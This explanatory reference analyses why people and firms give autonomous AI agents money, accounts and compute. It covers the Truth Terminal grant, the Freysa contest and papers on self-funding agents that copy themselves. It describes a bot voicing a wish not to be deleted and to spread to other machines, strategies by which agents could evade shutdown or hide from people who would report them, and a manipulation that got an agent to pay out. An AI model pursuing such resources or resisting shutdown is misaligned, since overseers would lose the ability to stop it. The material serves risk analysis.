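# Why people, companies and states help autonomous AI systems get money, accounts and computing power

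## What an AI needs from people, and when helping it pays

An autonomous AI system, or agent, plans and takes many steps toward a goal, using software, accounts or money, without a person approving each step. It normally acts on behalf of a principal, a person or organisation that can direct or stop it. The principal may be a bank with thousands of agents in its back office or a student with one on a laptop. In both cases the agent works with things that belong to somebody else. A company owns the servers, a person signed up for the accounts, and the money is held in the name of a person or company.

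Assistance means giving an AI system a resource it could not otherwise use, whether or not harm follows. The giver can be a person or an organisation, and nearly all assistance is ordinary business. It becomes a safety problem when the resource lets an agent do things that the public, or the person or organisation it works for, would want to stop but no longer can. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a paper on agents that hire people to commit crimes, traces such schemes to a user who intends the crime, an outsider who plants instructions in the material the agent reads (a prompt injection), or misalignment, in which the agent pursues goals that conflict with those of its developers or users.

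An AI system can become misaligned without anyone meaning harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only while the coin stayed in place.

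Loss of control is a state in which AI systems operate outside human control and control is very hard or impossible to recover, though definitions differ on whether recovery is possible. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares definitions from law, policy and research, and finds that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models allows for recovery while several others do not. It proposes a scale with three levels instead. "Deviation" covers events that do some harm but that people can contain fairly easily, "bounded" loss of control covers great damage that people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, such as human extinction. Experts disagree about whether the severe end of the scale is plausible.

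Bengio and colleagues say the severe scenarios would require three things: an AI capable of undermining human control, a propensity to use that capability, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Developers shape the first two, while the third also involves everyone else. Bengio and colleagues divide the opportunity into the criticality of the systems the AI touches, its access (internet connections, cloud servers, channels to people) and its permissions (authority to run code, move money or open accounts), all of which people grant.

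### The resources and their holders

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) lists what a misaligned system would need to gain power over people. The list is old by the field's standards, but it has aged well because it covers needs more than abilities.

An AI with money can buy most of the other things it needs. Banks, investors, employers and customers hold money, and Carlsmith suggests that an AI could get it through theft, investment, selling goods and services, or influencing people who are already rich. A crypto wallet, which stores digital money and is controlled by whoever holds its secret key, lets an AI keep money without a bank, though somebody still has to put money in. Carlsmith also gives an example in which a laboratory notices that its system tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts the system down. Stopping the AI is easy in this case because the laboratory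 is still running it.

Banks, cloud companies and online platforms provide accounts and identity, and in many cases they must establish who their customer is (an identity check, or "know your customer"). Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that models could not reliably pass the checks required to rent cloud servers. The replication tests they show used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are long out of date, so the finding is unreliable. Even if models still cannot pass these checks, a human accomplice can pass them with his own passport.

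Compute means the chips and servers an AI system runs on, whether owned, rented or granted. Cloud providers and data-centre owners have most of it. With more compute, a misaligned system could run more copies of itself, think faster and train other systems. Carlsmith lists hacking, buying, renting and manufacturing as ways to get it. Manufacturing is by far the hardest, since a chip factory costs billions of dollars. Renting is cheap and quick, but it requires a provider willing to rent to the system.

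He lists four ways an agent can get human labour: payment, promises, persuasion and coercion. How much of that labour it needs depends on how far people have automated the world around it. If a robot can carry a parcel or connect a cable, the agent only needs control of the robot; otherwise it has to find a person to do the job.

Legal standing is the right to own property, sign contracts and appear in court, and legislatures and courts grant it. An agent today acts through the standing of its principal. *How to Count AIs* (2026) defends a corporate form for AIs, the "A-corp", against the worry that it would hasten a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop doing so. It argues that A-corps would draw AI wealth to places where authorities can monitor it, confiscate it and dissolve the corporation that owns it, whereas agents without such a form would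 gather resources less visibly. The argument seems right about the assets an agent chooses to register, but it is weaker for the case that worries people most, because an agent could register some assets and hide others.

Governments, armed forces, utilities and factory owners hold authority over physical systems. They usually give an AI this authority as a permission, which an operator can grant by changing settings. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to widen such permissions over time, until society reaches what they call a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get by themselves, enough resources and permissions to cause a loss of control as soon as misalignment or a malfunction triggers it. They recommend the principle of least privilege, which means giving a system only the permissions its task requires.

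An agent does not need a separate helper for each of these resources, because it can use one to get another. In an afternoon, one person can open a company, a bank account and a cloud account in his own name, which gives the agent legal standing, an identity and a way to pay for compute.

### Four kinds of helper

Helpers differ in what they know and in what they want, and the two together sort them into four classes.

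Unaware helpers do not know that the recipient is an AI, or do not know what the help is for. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) describes suppliers of compute who sell through a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that releases payment once its conditions are met. The buyer uses a pseudonym, so a well-meaning seller may never learn that the buyer is an AI. Hired workers can be in the same position. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* compares an agent to the planner in a heist film, who may be the only one who knows the whole plan, while the crew are told only what they need to know. A driver who moves a box from one address to another cannot work out the scheme from that task alone.

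Indifferent helpers could find out whether a customer is an autonomous AI, but they don't ask. A vendor whose smart contract serves any wallet on the network partly fits this description, because he has set up his business so that the question never comes up. He charges the usual price and has no special interest in the outcome.

Profiting helpers know or strongly suspect that they are helping an AI, and go ahead because the AI or its cause pays well. The paper on smart contracts says an agent might attract suppliers such as corruptible politicians and vendors of stolen passwords, because the contract guarantees payment and the seller does not have to trust the buyer. Ordinarily, an anonymous criminal client with no reputation would have trouble hiring anyone.

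Committed helpers want the AI to have the resource. Bengio and colleagues mention malice, the belief that less human control over AI would be good, and emotional attachment, which may lead some people to seek to remove restrictions for ethical reasons. They add that nobody knows how common these motives are, or whether the people who have them could act on them. Aeon's *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet* calls the most extreme of these helpers the "apocalyptic residual" and argues that some fraction of humanity would choose any given action, however immoral or self-defeating, out of ideological hatred, revenge or delusion, or as part of an extortion plot.

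People can move between classes. If the driver opens the box, for example, he then knows, or should know, what he is helping with. If he carries on when the scheme may let an AI escape or erode human control, he becomes complicit.

### The helper's decision

Economists have written little about existential risk from AI, as *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) points out, and most of what they have written weighs growth against risk for society as a whole. That paper models whether a misaligned and acquisitive superintelligence does better by trading with people or by stealing from them. The model below covers the person on the other side of the trade. It is this reference's own illustration, and its figures are round numbers chosen to show proportions, not estimates.

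A self-interested helper comes out ahead when

gain > (chance that the help causes a catastrophe × the helper's own loss in it) + (chance of getting caught × penalty)

For society as a whole the help is worth having only when

gain > chance that the help causes a catastrophe × everyone's loss in it

Suppose somebody offers a systems administrator $100,000 to leave an AI agent running on servers where it should not be, and doing so has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that costs the world $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output. The expected social cost is $10 billion, a hundred thousand times the bribe. If the catastrophe would cost the administrator personally $10 million, about the value regulators in rich countries assign to a death, his expected private cost is only $1,000. He therefore expects to gain $99,000, before any penalty.

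At these stakes, the administrator gains from any offer in which the chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 100, but society gains only if the chance is below 1 in a billion. Between those two figures, accepting serves his narrow self-interest, but everyone else should want him to refuse. The example also assumes that he would lose more than an average person's share of a $100 trillion loss, which is about $12,500. With that share, his expected private cost would fall to $1.25.

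Penalties can deter him, but only if they are large. If he has a 10% chance of getting caught, the penalty must exceed $990,000 to change his mind. At 1%, it must exceed $9.9 million, which few private people could pay, so fines alone would not be enough.

Carlsmith makes the same argument in words, saying that deploying a risky AI system can be rational for each company but very bad for society in expectation. He compares this to carbon emissions, where the emitter gets the benefit but everyone shares the harm. He acknowledges an obvious weakness in the comparison, which is that an AI catastrophe could kill the decision-maker and his family, perhaps soon, while climate change rarely threatens an emitter in that way. He answers that any single choice may add very little to the risk, but the small risks add up across many actors.

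The example supports his claim. Suppose 10,000 people each accept the administrator's deal, and the risks are independent. The catastrophe is then about 63% likely, so each person has accepted a 63% chance of losing $10 million in return for $100,000, which is a very bad deal. But anyone who backs out alone reduces his own expected loss by only about $370, so he still does better to take the $100,000. They would all be better off if they agreed to refuse, even though each could gain by breaking the agreement.

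The helper's gain is also early and certain, while any harm comes later. Carlsmith observes that a system that will seek power later can still be profitable, or useful against real social problems, in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues call the general pattern a market failure, and add that private actors have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. These incentives don't make disaster inevitable. Carlsmith notes that drug companies compete fiercely and have strong reasons to be first, yet there is no general race to the bottom on drug safety, possibly because regulation, liability and the market itself have raised minimum standards.

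### Why numbers matter

An AI may need only one helper. If so, a low chance that any given person agrees is poor protection, because at least one person in a large population may still say yes.

If 10 million people are able to help an AI system, and each independently has a 1 in 10 million chance of doing so, the chance that nobody helps is (1 − 1/10,000,000)^10,000,000, or about 37%. The chance that at least one person helps is about 63%. To push it below 1%, the chance per person would have to fall to about 1 in a billion. Cutting the number of people able to help by the same factor would work just as well, and is probably easier than making each person less likely to help.

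This calculation doesn't include motive. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a general version in which everyone means well. Each member of a group can act alone in a way that affects everyone. Each honestly estimates, with some random error, whether the action would do more good than harm, and acts if the estimate is favorable. Whether anyone acts then depends on the most optimistic member, whose estimate is probably too high. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported European rabbits into Australia in 1859 and reportedly said that a few could do little harm. Many others could have introduced them but had not.

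The formula is short. Let V be the true value of the action, which is negative if the action is harmful, and let F be the cumulative distribution of the errors, so that F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x. One person wrongly judges a harmful action to be good with probability p = 1 − F(−V). With N people, the probability that at least one makes that mistake is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

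If V is −1 and the errors follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, then p, the chance that a single person gets it wrong, is about 16%. The chance of a wrong action rises to about 50% with four people, 82% with ten and 97% with twenty, even though nobody in the model is biased or selfish.

The idea comes from auctions. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, restates the "winner's curse": those who win an auction may have paid too much, because everybody else thought the item was worth less. Experienced bidders correct for this by bidding below their own estimate, and Bostrom and colleagues show that the same correction works here. A careful person estimates the value of an action on the assumption that everyone else has considered it and declined. In their worked example, where the true value and the errors both follow a standard normal distribution, a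 person acting alone should go ahead whenever the evidence looks positive at all. If two people could act, each should wait until it reads at least 0.54, and if four could, until it reads at least 1. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a forum post, stresses this point and argues that people wrongly think the curse affects all agents, including rational ones. That is a fair point, but it offers little reassurance about helpers. Somebody about to free an AI because he thinks it deserves freedom would have to treat the inaction of everyone else in his position as evidence against his conclusion, and such people seem unlikely to reason that way.

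For people who can't do the calculation, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people should be less willing to act alone when many others could do the same thing. They might, for instance, defer to an institution or to what a majority of those others would decide. Whistleblowers are an obvious problem for this principle. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, and most of his colleagues with the same clearance would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a critical essay, uses this concession against them. To defend the principle, they suggest that the successes of lone dissenters may be easier to remember than the failures, and that people in past centuries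 may have deferred too much, which held back independent action.

The critics are probably right about leaks and science. Helping an AI escape human control is different because the mistake may be impossible to undo, and Bostrom and colleagues say the problem is worse in such cases. Their model also leaves out a large share of helpers, those who act for profit, who need only a good enough offer and don't have to misjudge the common good.

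### When someone reports it first

Approaching more people also works against the AI. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse has a mirror image, in which any one member of a group can spoil a plan that the others would let through. A person who reports an AI's approach to the police, the press or the developer is a spoiler in this sense, and may also be able to act without anyone else's agreement.

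Suppose an agent approaches people one at a time, that 1% of them help, 10% report it, and the other 89% do nothing. Those who do nothing drop out of the sum, because the agent simply moves on to the next person. What remains is a race between helpers and reporters:

chance that a helper comes first = 1% / (1% + 10%) = 1/11, or about 9%

On average, an AI has to approach about nine people before one either helps it or reports it, and ten times in eleven that person reports it. A scheme that needs several knowing accomplices is much less likely to succeed. The chance of finding two helpers before the first report is 1 in 121, and of finding three, 1 in 1,331. A crew gives a plan more ways to fail, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* observes that the original plan in heist films almost always fails.

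The result depends on the ratio between the two rates, which can vary widely. If only one report in ten leads anyone to act, effective reporters are as common as helpers, and either is equally likely to come first. If the agent can pick out likely sympathizers, so that 10% help and 1% report, a helper comes first 91% of the time. People who don't realise they are dealing with an AI have nothing to report. Carlsmith lists impersonating humans and operating behind a shell company as ways a system might keep its activities secret. An agent that can do either has good reason to prefer helpers who don't know it is an AI, even when it could pay people who do.

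It also matters whether people volunteer or the AI has to ask them. The 63% in the earlier example refers to people who might volunteer, and someone who copies an AI onto his own machine at home gives nobody else a chance to report him. An AI that has to look for help exposes itself with each request.

### What the model leaves out

The helper in the model has no conscience, but most people have one, and even a weak one could be enough to make them refuse. In the administrator's case, the expected loss to everyone else is about $10 billion. If he gave other people's losses even one hundred-thousandth of the weight he gives his own, they would count as a $100,000 loss to him, and he would turn the money down. So the model describes people who either care almost nothing for strangers or don't believe in the risk, and the second group is surely larger. For committed helpers, conscience can be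 a reason to help, since they may think they are doing right by the AI or the world.

People's decisions are also linked in ways the model leaves out, because people read the same news, work for the same firms and receive the same persuasive messages. Suppose the 10 million potential helpers came in blocks of a thousand who always decide alike, and each block had a 1 in 10 million chance of saying yes. The chance that anyone helps would drop from 63% to about 0.1%, but a thousand people would then help at once, so the expected number of helpers would still be one. Linked decisions are therefore less dangerous if the AI needs only one helper, but more dangerous if it needs many. Competition also links decisions, since a firm that would have tightly restricted its AI agents may loosen those restrictions because a rival has.

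Mistaken beliefs about the risk affect the conscientious helper's decision much more than the profiting helper's. The administrator's threshold was 1 in 100. He takes the money whether he thinks the chance of catastrophe is zero or 1 in 200, so better information in that range would not change what he does. Someone who counted everyone's losses in full would have a threshold of 1 in a billion. No one can measure a probability that small, so that person's decision depends on whom they believe, and the AI may be among those trying to convince them. Carlsmith expects that a system which stands to gain from human trust will have an incentive to appeal to moral concern about how people treat it, whether or not the concern is legitimate. He thinks it will be legitimate in at least some cases.

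## Rich patrons and small donors who give an AI money

In July 2024 Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), gave $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that had asked him for money on X. By the end of the year the bot's crypto wallet was worth about a million dollars on paper, mostly because strangers had sent it coins hoping to get rich. Although the affair was partly a joke and a human had the final say over everything the bot posted, it is still the best-known case of people giving money to an AI because the AI appealed to them.

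### A bot and its first helper

Truth Terminal came out of an experiment by Andy Ayrey, a developer from New Zealand. He had set up two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus to talk to each other endlessly, and posted the conversations on a website called Infinite Backrooms. He told Pirate Wires, an online magazine that interviewed him in 2025, that in one of about 9,000 conversations the two models invented a mock religion around "goatse", an obscene picture from the early days of the web. Ayrey then trained a new model on his own chats with Claude, hoping to make a copy of himself. A mistake in his code gave far too much weight to the moments when something he said made Claude refuse. The resulting model was a crude, attention-seeking version of Ayrey as a teenager, obsessed with the goatse religion.

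Pirate Wires calls the bot "egregiously misaligned", which is true in the sense that Ayrey had not meant to build it. But he liked the result, so its goals and his were soon hard to tell apart. The bot wrote that it did not want him to delete it and that it wanted to get onto other computers. Ayrey responded by giving it an account on X, where it could make its case. He later said in a podcast interview that he had chosen to play a gullible researcher whom a language model manipulates into doing its bidding. Whether or not he was acting, he provided the account, the wallet and the computer, and nobody else could have given the bot anything without him.

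### The grant

Andreessen was one of the bot's first few dozen followers. International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* describes their public exchange. The bot said they were discussing "buying me and releasing me", and then refused to be bought. It asked for a "mandate" that people would respect its intentions, and for Andreessen to be obliged to release it, or an equally good model, as open source. Andreessen suggested a grant instead of an investment and asked what it needed. The bot listed its own computer processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for "AI tunings" and $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security", in case it lost the ability to earn. Andreessen called the terms "acceptable" and asked for a bitcoin address.

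Andreessen paid about what the bot had asked for. The two cash items come to between $30,000 and $45,000, so $50,000 covered the upper figure and left $5,000 for the hardware and anything else. He gave the money as a grant, whereas an investor normally gets a share of the business and some say in how it spends its money. Andreessen asked for neither in public, though he said he looked forward to updates.

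The reserve for "financial security" would deserve the most attention if a more capable agent asked for it. An agent that depends on a monthly allowance stops when its principal stops paying, unless it controls savings that can keep it running for a while. At roughly $2 an hour per high-end AI chip, $50,000 rents an eight-chip server for about four months. Truth Terminal could not have rented anything itself, because it only produced text and relied on Ayrey to carry out what it proposed.

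After the grant to Truth Terminal, Conor Grogan, a director at the crypto exchange Coinbase, offered to help it create a wallet securely. In Carlsmith's example, by contrast, an AI is shut down for trying to open a Bitcoin wallet. The Daily Dot quotes a list of goals that Truth Terminal published, which began with "recursive self improvement", more compute and a token launch to raise $5 million. A safety researcher could have used the same list as an example of what to watch for. But it also included weird movies and memes, and people seem to have taken all of it as comedy. They were probably right about this bot. The worry is that the same jokes would make people just as relaxed about a system that could act on such a list.

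### Why Andreessen paid

Amusement is the best-supported motive. On his podcast, Andreessen called the project hilarious and described the payment as a one-time grant. Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) also praise the bot's "often hilarious content" on the episode's page, *Truth Terminal*. Andreessen's behavior gives some evidence of curiosity too. He asked the bot what it needed, wanted to hear how it got on, and later spent much of an episode on what happens when a language model absorbs internet memes and postmodern theory.

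Any other motive is inference. Publicity looks more like a side benefit than Andreessen's aim, because in July the bot had a tiny audience and a man with his following had cheaper ways to get attention. Still, the exchange took place in public, and the firm made good use of it afterwards. Its crypto arm, a16z crypto, ran the episode a second time as *AI bots & memecoins*.

His belief in AI progress is easy to document, but it is hard to show that it led to the grant. In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", a 2023 essay, he argued that slowing AI down would cause deaths. Someone who believes that will not be put off by a chatbot asking for its freedom. This explains why he had no objection to giving the money, but not why he chose to give it.

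Andreessen has a similar financial motive. His firm, a16z, invests in crypto, and an AI that receives bitcoin is a good advertisement for the idea that software needs money that works without banks. The firm was still promoting this idea in April 2026, when it featured a clip in which a speaker claimed, "It's now obvious that AI agents are going to need money". The legal notice under the 2024 episode states that the firm acts in its own financial interest when it invests in tokens, but this is standard wording and not evidence that Andreessen or the firm owned any of the coins that later made the bot rich.

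The distinction matters because how much people would give depends heavily on their motive. Few people would spend a large part of their fortune on a joke, but someone who expects a return or believes he is serving a cause might. The very rich, though, can give a lot even as a joke. To a person with $1 billion, $50,000 is the same share of wealth as $5 is to a person with $100,000. The world has roughly 3,000 billionaires. If each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of making such a gift on a whim, the chance that at least one would do it is about 95%.

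### How a token recruits donors

In October 2024 the bot was posting about a new species of goatse called "Goatseus Maximus". An anonymous person used Pump.fun, a site where anyone can create a cryptocurrency in minutes, to make a coin with that name and the ticker GOAT. It was a memecoin, a coin named after a joke and with no business behind it. Ayrey said neither he nor the bot had made it. People sent GOAT coins to the bot's wallet, and the bot endorsed the coin on X.

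GOAT's total market value reached $225 million within days, according to Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin*. Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* valued the bot's wallet at more than $500,000 when GOAT's market value was just under $300 million. GOAT was worth $1.3 billion at its peak, Pirate Wires reports. Fartcoin, another coin inspired by the bot's posts, passed $1 billion in December 2024, Fortune reported, and $2.4 billion a month later.

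A coin's market value is its latest price multiplied by the number of coins, and buyers have usually spent far less than that. Ayrey counted about 1.25 million GOAT in the wallet, out of roughly a billion in existence. At 82 cents each, they were worth a little over $1 million, if he could have sold them without pushing the price down. Andreessen's part in this is smaller than his firm suggests. Horowitz and Andreessen say that the grant gave the bot the ambition to launch a token, which eventually led to GOAT. But the bot had already described its token plan during the July exchange, and the person who made GOAT three months later had no known connection to the grant.

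People donated coins for a simple reason. Suppose someone owns a quantity of a new coin and sends a fraction g of it to the bot. If the gift gets the bot to mention the coin, and the price then changes by a factor r, the donor comes out ahead when

(1 − g) × r > 1

Pirate Wires describes scammers and fans creating thousands of coins in the bot's honor and donating some of them, hoping the attention would drive up the price. Someone who holds $10,000 worth of a coin and gives away a tenth breaks even if the price rises by about 11%. If the price doubles, the remaining coins are worth $18,000. A coin made that morning may have no buyers, so most donors lost little if the bot ignored them.

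The profit-seeking helpers in the previous section expected the AI to pay them, which an AI with no money cannot do. With a token, the helper's profit comes from people who buy the coin later, so the AI only has to be famous. While the price is rising, the AI's holdings gain value along with the donors', so their interests align, but these gains come at the expense of people who buy near the top.

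Holding a coin probably also affects what people say about the AI. An owner of GOAT who came to think the bot was dangerous would lower the value of his own coins by saying so, and would gain by praising its cleverness and independence. That would favor the people who help an AI over those who report it. The bot's July posts included a version of this idea, a plan to sell its token only to users who had interacted with it enough, so that only people with "a genuine interest in seeing me grow" would be in a position to sabotage it. GOAT had no such restriction, so anyone with a few dollars could buy it.

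The arrangement had weaknesses, most of which hurt the bot. Speculators tweeted at it constantly, and it once promoted a token after someone threatened to throw it into a bathtub with a microwave. By then, donors were influencing the AI at least as much as it was influencing them. A hacker also broke into Ayrey's accounts and used them to promote coins and then dump them on buyers. Ayrey eventually built a filter that reduced the bot's dealings with crypto, which shows how easily he could reduce the donations.

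### Was it really a gift to an AI?

Protos considers the popular story close to fake news, because Ayrey controlled the account, changed the bot's code and could have switched it off at any moment. In its view, Andreessen knew he was giving money to a man, and the two played up the bot's independence for an audience. Ayrey's statements support much of this. He said that the bot's "tweets are its own", but also that he checked them before they went out. That checking contradicts the entry *Andy Ayrey* in the crypto encyclopedia IQ.wiki, which describes the bot as producing its posts without human involvement.

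Protos is right about control. Ayrey was the bot's principal throughout, and the money was almost certainly his legally. In January 2025 he set up a foundation that lets the bot enter into contracts with the help of human custodians. This makes the arrangement more formal, but humans can still control the assets. He has also said that the bot repeatedly offers to give him all its memecoin money, and that he hopes it will one day choose to invest and sit on his board. All of this depends on what he allows. It is hard to say how much is left in the wallet in 2026, because its value depends on coins that can lose most of their price in a week.

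But the objection is much weaker on the question of why people gave. Ayrey was an obscure developer, and it is hard to believe that Andreessen would have sent him $50,000 if he had asked in his own name for money to buy a computer and save some. The bot's requests and personality drew the money. Many of the small donors, by contrast, falsely believed that an AI had created GOAT, which shows that a story about an independent AI can raise money even when it isn't true. Many others didn't care as long as the price went up, and they would presumably pay just as readily if the story were true.

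Ayrey's presence may also have made giving easier, because a donor with doubts could tell himself that a sensible person was reading every post and could shut the AI down. The case is therefore weak evidence of how many people would give to an AI that had no human guardian, or one whose guardian had lost control of it. It is better evidence about AIs with a willing guardian. An AI looking for money would have good reason to find one, since a guardian reassures the public as well as lending the AI his name. But if he is devoted to the AI, his judgment is little protection for donors who rely on it.

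The case is also a poor guide to how often people give. Truth Terminal is famous because a billionaire noticed it, and we rarely hear about the many bots that asked for money and got none. One of its few dozen early followers sent $50,000, but that doesn't mean the same share of followers would give to other bots.

### Contests and charity drives

Other agents have received money from members of the public who hoped to win a prize. Anonymous developers launched Freysa in November 2024, put it in charge of a prize fund and instructed it never to give the money away. Anyone could pay a fee to send it a message and try to persuade it to release the money, and most of each fee went into the fund. After 481 failed attempts, a player convinced it that its function for paying money out was for taking money in, and he won about $47,000.

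The players in this contest paid an AI fees that rose to hundreds of dollars a message, but each was trying to take the whole fund, so they weren't patrons in Andreessen's sense. The game shows that an AI can raise money from people who have no sympathy for it if it offers them a gamble. It also shows how badly an agent of that time could guard its money, which limits how much a gift would have helped it.

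In the spring of 2025, the AI Village, a project of the non-profit Sage, tried something closer to ordinary fundraising. It gave several AI agents their own computers and a shared chat, and asked them to raise as much as they could for charity. Over about a month they collected roughly $2,000, mainly for Helen Keller International, which works against malnutrition and blindness. The agents chose the charities, set up the donation pages and promoted them, while people watched and sometimes helped. Because the money went to the charities, donors had no prospect of a profit, and the agents' appeals had to compete with other good causes online.

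The Village agents' two thousand dollars is far less than Truth Terminal's million, even though they could use a computer and Truth Terminal could only write. But Truth Terminal had a rich admirer and a crowd that stood to gain from its fame. No later gift from a billionaire or a fund to an agent has become nearly as well known as Andreessen's. Investors have put far larger sums into companies that build agents, but they expect a return and get a legal claim on a firm that people run.

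## Builders who set up AI agents to pay their own way

Several developers have tried to build an agent that earns as much as it spends, which could keep running even after donated money ran out. Their reasons are mostly ordinary. *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* (Christopher, 2026) starts from the bills that hobbyists run up with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that wakes at set intervals to look for work. Each time it wakes, its owner pays for inference, which means running the AI model. An agent that paid this bill would cost its owner nothing, and one that earned more would provide an income.

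Other builders object on principle to agents depending on people. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, proposes a system in which agents bid for chips and electricity with money they have earned, and argues that agents which rely on human intermediaries "remain tools rather than participants". Xu also thinks that people could not supervise millions of agents by hand and that agents should therefore have more independence, though a safety researcher would more likely conclude that people should run fewer agents.

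These builders know they are helping an AI. They may give it more than any other helper does, because they supply the code, the wallet and money for the first few weeks, after which the agent may not need them again.

### Four levels of independence

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that acquires and allocates resources to keep itself running, and that plans and acts through digital interfaces without ongoing human participation. Such an agent works without real-time oversight, pays its own way, adapts when conditions change, and can move or copy itself so that no single actor can easily shut it down. An agent can have only some of these properties, so the paper distinguishes four levels.

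At Level 1 the agent is an ordinary tool. A sponsor supplies the accounts, the compute and the means of payment, and can stop the agent by ending the process or revoking its credentials.

At Level 2 the agent controls money, buys its own services and is expected to earn at least what it costs to run. It is self-funding, but it still runs on a particular host or through someone's account. Shutting down that host or account stops the agent, however much money it has.

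A Level 3 agent can rent new machines and start copies of itself on them, passing on its keys, memory and instructions, so it can survive losing one machine. A Level 4 agent can also rewrite its strategies, tools and code as markets and platform rules change, testing each revision before adopting it. Qu and colleagues call the result "launch-and-detach" because the agent keeps running regardless of what its developer later wants.

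The analysis covers only agents whose developer sets the top-level goal, such as making money or surviving, and which never rewrite that goal. A Level 4 agent can therefore be a problem even if it is aligned with its developer, since it may still be doing exactly what the developer asked years after the developer stopped caring about the result.

### One week's accounts

An agent reaches Level 2 when, over a day, a week or some other period,

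expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + cloud servers + transaction fees + retries

Retry costs are what an agent spends on failed attempts. They can be large because the agent pays the same rate whether or not an attempt succeeds.

Qu and colleagues cite a developer who claimed on LinkedIn that his agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in one week. They also cite MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, which reports that its M2.5 model can run for about $1 an hour, or about $168 for a week of continuous use. An agent with that income and that cost would have about $32 left over.

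The two figures come from different systems, and the paper gives no independent confirmation of either, so the surplus is only illustrative. MiniMax's dollar probably covers only the model, and servers, tools and fees could easily use up the surplus. The agent would lose money at any running cost above $1.19 an hour. People who need demanding work from agents pay much more. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* puts median spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers at $2,400 a day in October 2026. That averages $100 an hour over 24 hours, although one researcher probably runs many agents at once.

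Costs are also falling quickly. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in ChatGPT Work in November 2026 and claims that it beat its predecessor on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026).

A gift of $50,000, the size of Andreessen's grant to Truth Terminal, would pay for about 5.7 years of operation at $168 a week, even if the agent earned nothing. On a rented eight-chip server, which costs about 16 times as much, the same money would last about four months. The first option costs less because the agent shares the model provider's machines with many other customers, but the provider can refuse to serve it. Running its own model on its own rented server would free the agent from that provider.

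The gift lasts much longer if the agent earns something. If it makes $150 a week, $18 less than it needs, the $50,000 would cover the shortfall for about 53 years. A donor who gave about $220,000 and found a way to invest it at 4% a year could pay the whole bill indefinitely, as long as running costs didn't rise. An agent with patrons therefore doesn't have to break even to keep running, and it can outlast the person who gave it the money.

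A gift of money could also increase what an agent can do, as well as how long it runs. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 481*, describes FrontierML, a benchmark that asks agents to build machine-learning models for 21 different tasks and gives them a wallet with $10, $50 or $200, which they can spend on data and training compute. Stronger agents reliably did better when they had more to spend. This only suggests that a gift would make an agent more capable, because the agents were building models for set tasks rather than improving themselves.

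### Copies and shutdowns

A single self-funding agent is still easy to stop. For a Level 3 agent, Qu and colleagues give a second condition:

rate at which new copies start > rate at which copies are shut down

The two conditions are connected, since an agent has to save for its copies. If it gives each copy enough money to run for four weeks, which is $672 at a dollar an hour, and has a surplus of $32 a week, it can afford one copy every 21 weeks. If platforms and authorities shut down the average copy sooner than that, the line tends to die out, even though every copy is profitable while it runs.

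Meeting the condition does not guarantee survival either. If copies start and stop at random and independently, the chance that a single agent's line eventually dies out is the shutdown rate divided by the start rate. Suppose each copy lasts 42 weeks on average and produces a new one every 21 weeks. A line that starts with one agent still has a 50% chance of dying out, because someone may shut that agent down before it copies itself. Starting with ten agents lowers the chance to about 0.1%.

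Here too, a patron can do in a day what might take an agent years on its own. At $672 each, $50,000 pays for 74 copies. The copies would be less safe than that number suggests, because shutdowns are rarely independent. If all 74 used the same cloud company or the same company's model, one decision by that company could stop them all.

Qu and colleagues consider the objection that cloud providers, platforms and governments will prevent such agents. They reply that an agent can spread over several providers and countries, so central control affects how common these agents are, not whether they exist. That is probably true, but it weakens their case more than they suggest. By their own condition, the authorities could stop the agents without finding every copy, as long as they find copies faster than the agents can pay for new ones. With agents earning a surplus of $32 a week, the authorities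 would have months to do so. The reply is much stronger for agents that earn a lot or have patrons who pay for them.

### Who keeps the surplus

A developer whose agent makes copies of itself has to decide where the copies' earnings go, and Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements. With independent wallets, each copy keeps everything it earns, and the developer has neither income nor control. With a shared wallet, all the copies pay into and draw on one fund, and the developer can take money out because he set it up. In the dual-wallet or "taxation" arrangement, each copy has a private wallet for its costs. Once the balance passes a set level, the copy sends part of the surplus to a second wallet that it shares with the developer.

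A developer running 1,000 agents, each with the $32 weekly surplus, would get nothing from independent wallets, up to $32,000 a week from a shared wallet, or $16,000 a week from a 50% tax. Qu and colleagues expect the shared and taxed arrangements to appear first for this reason, which seems right.

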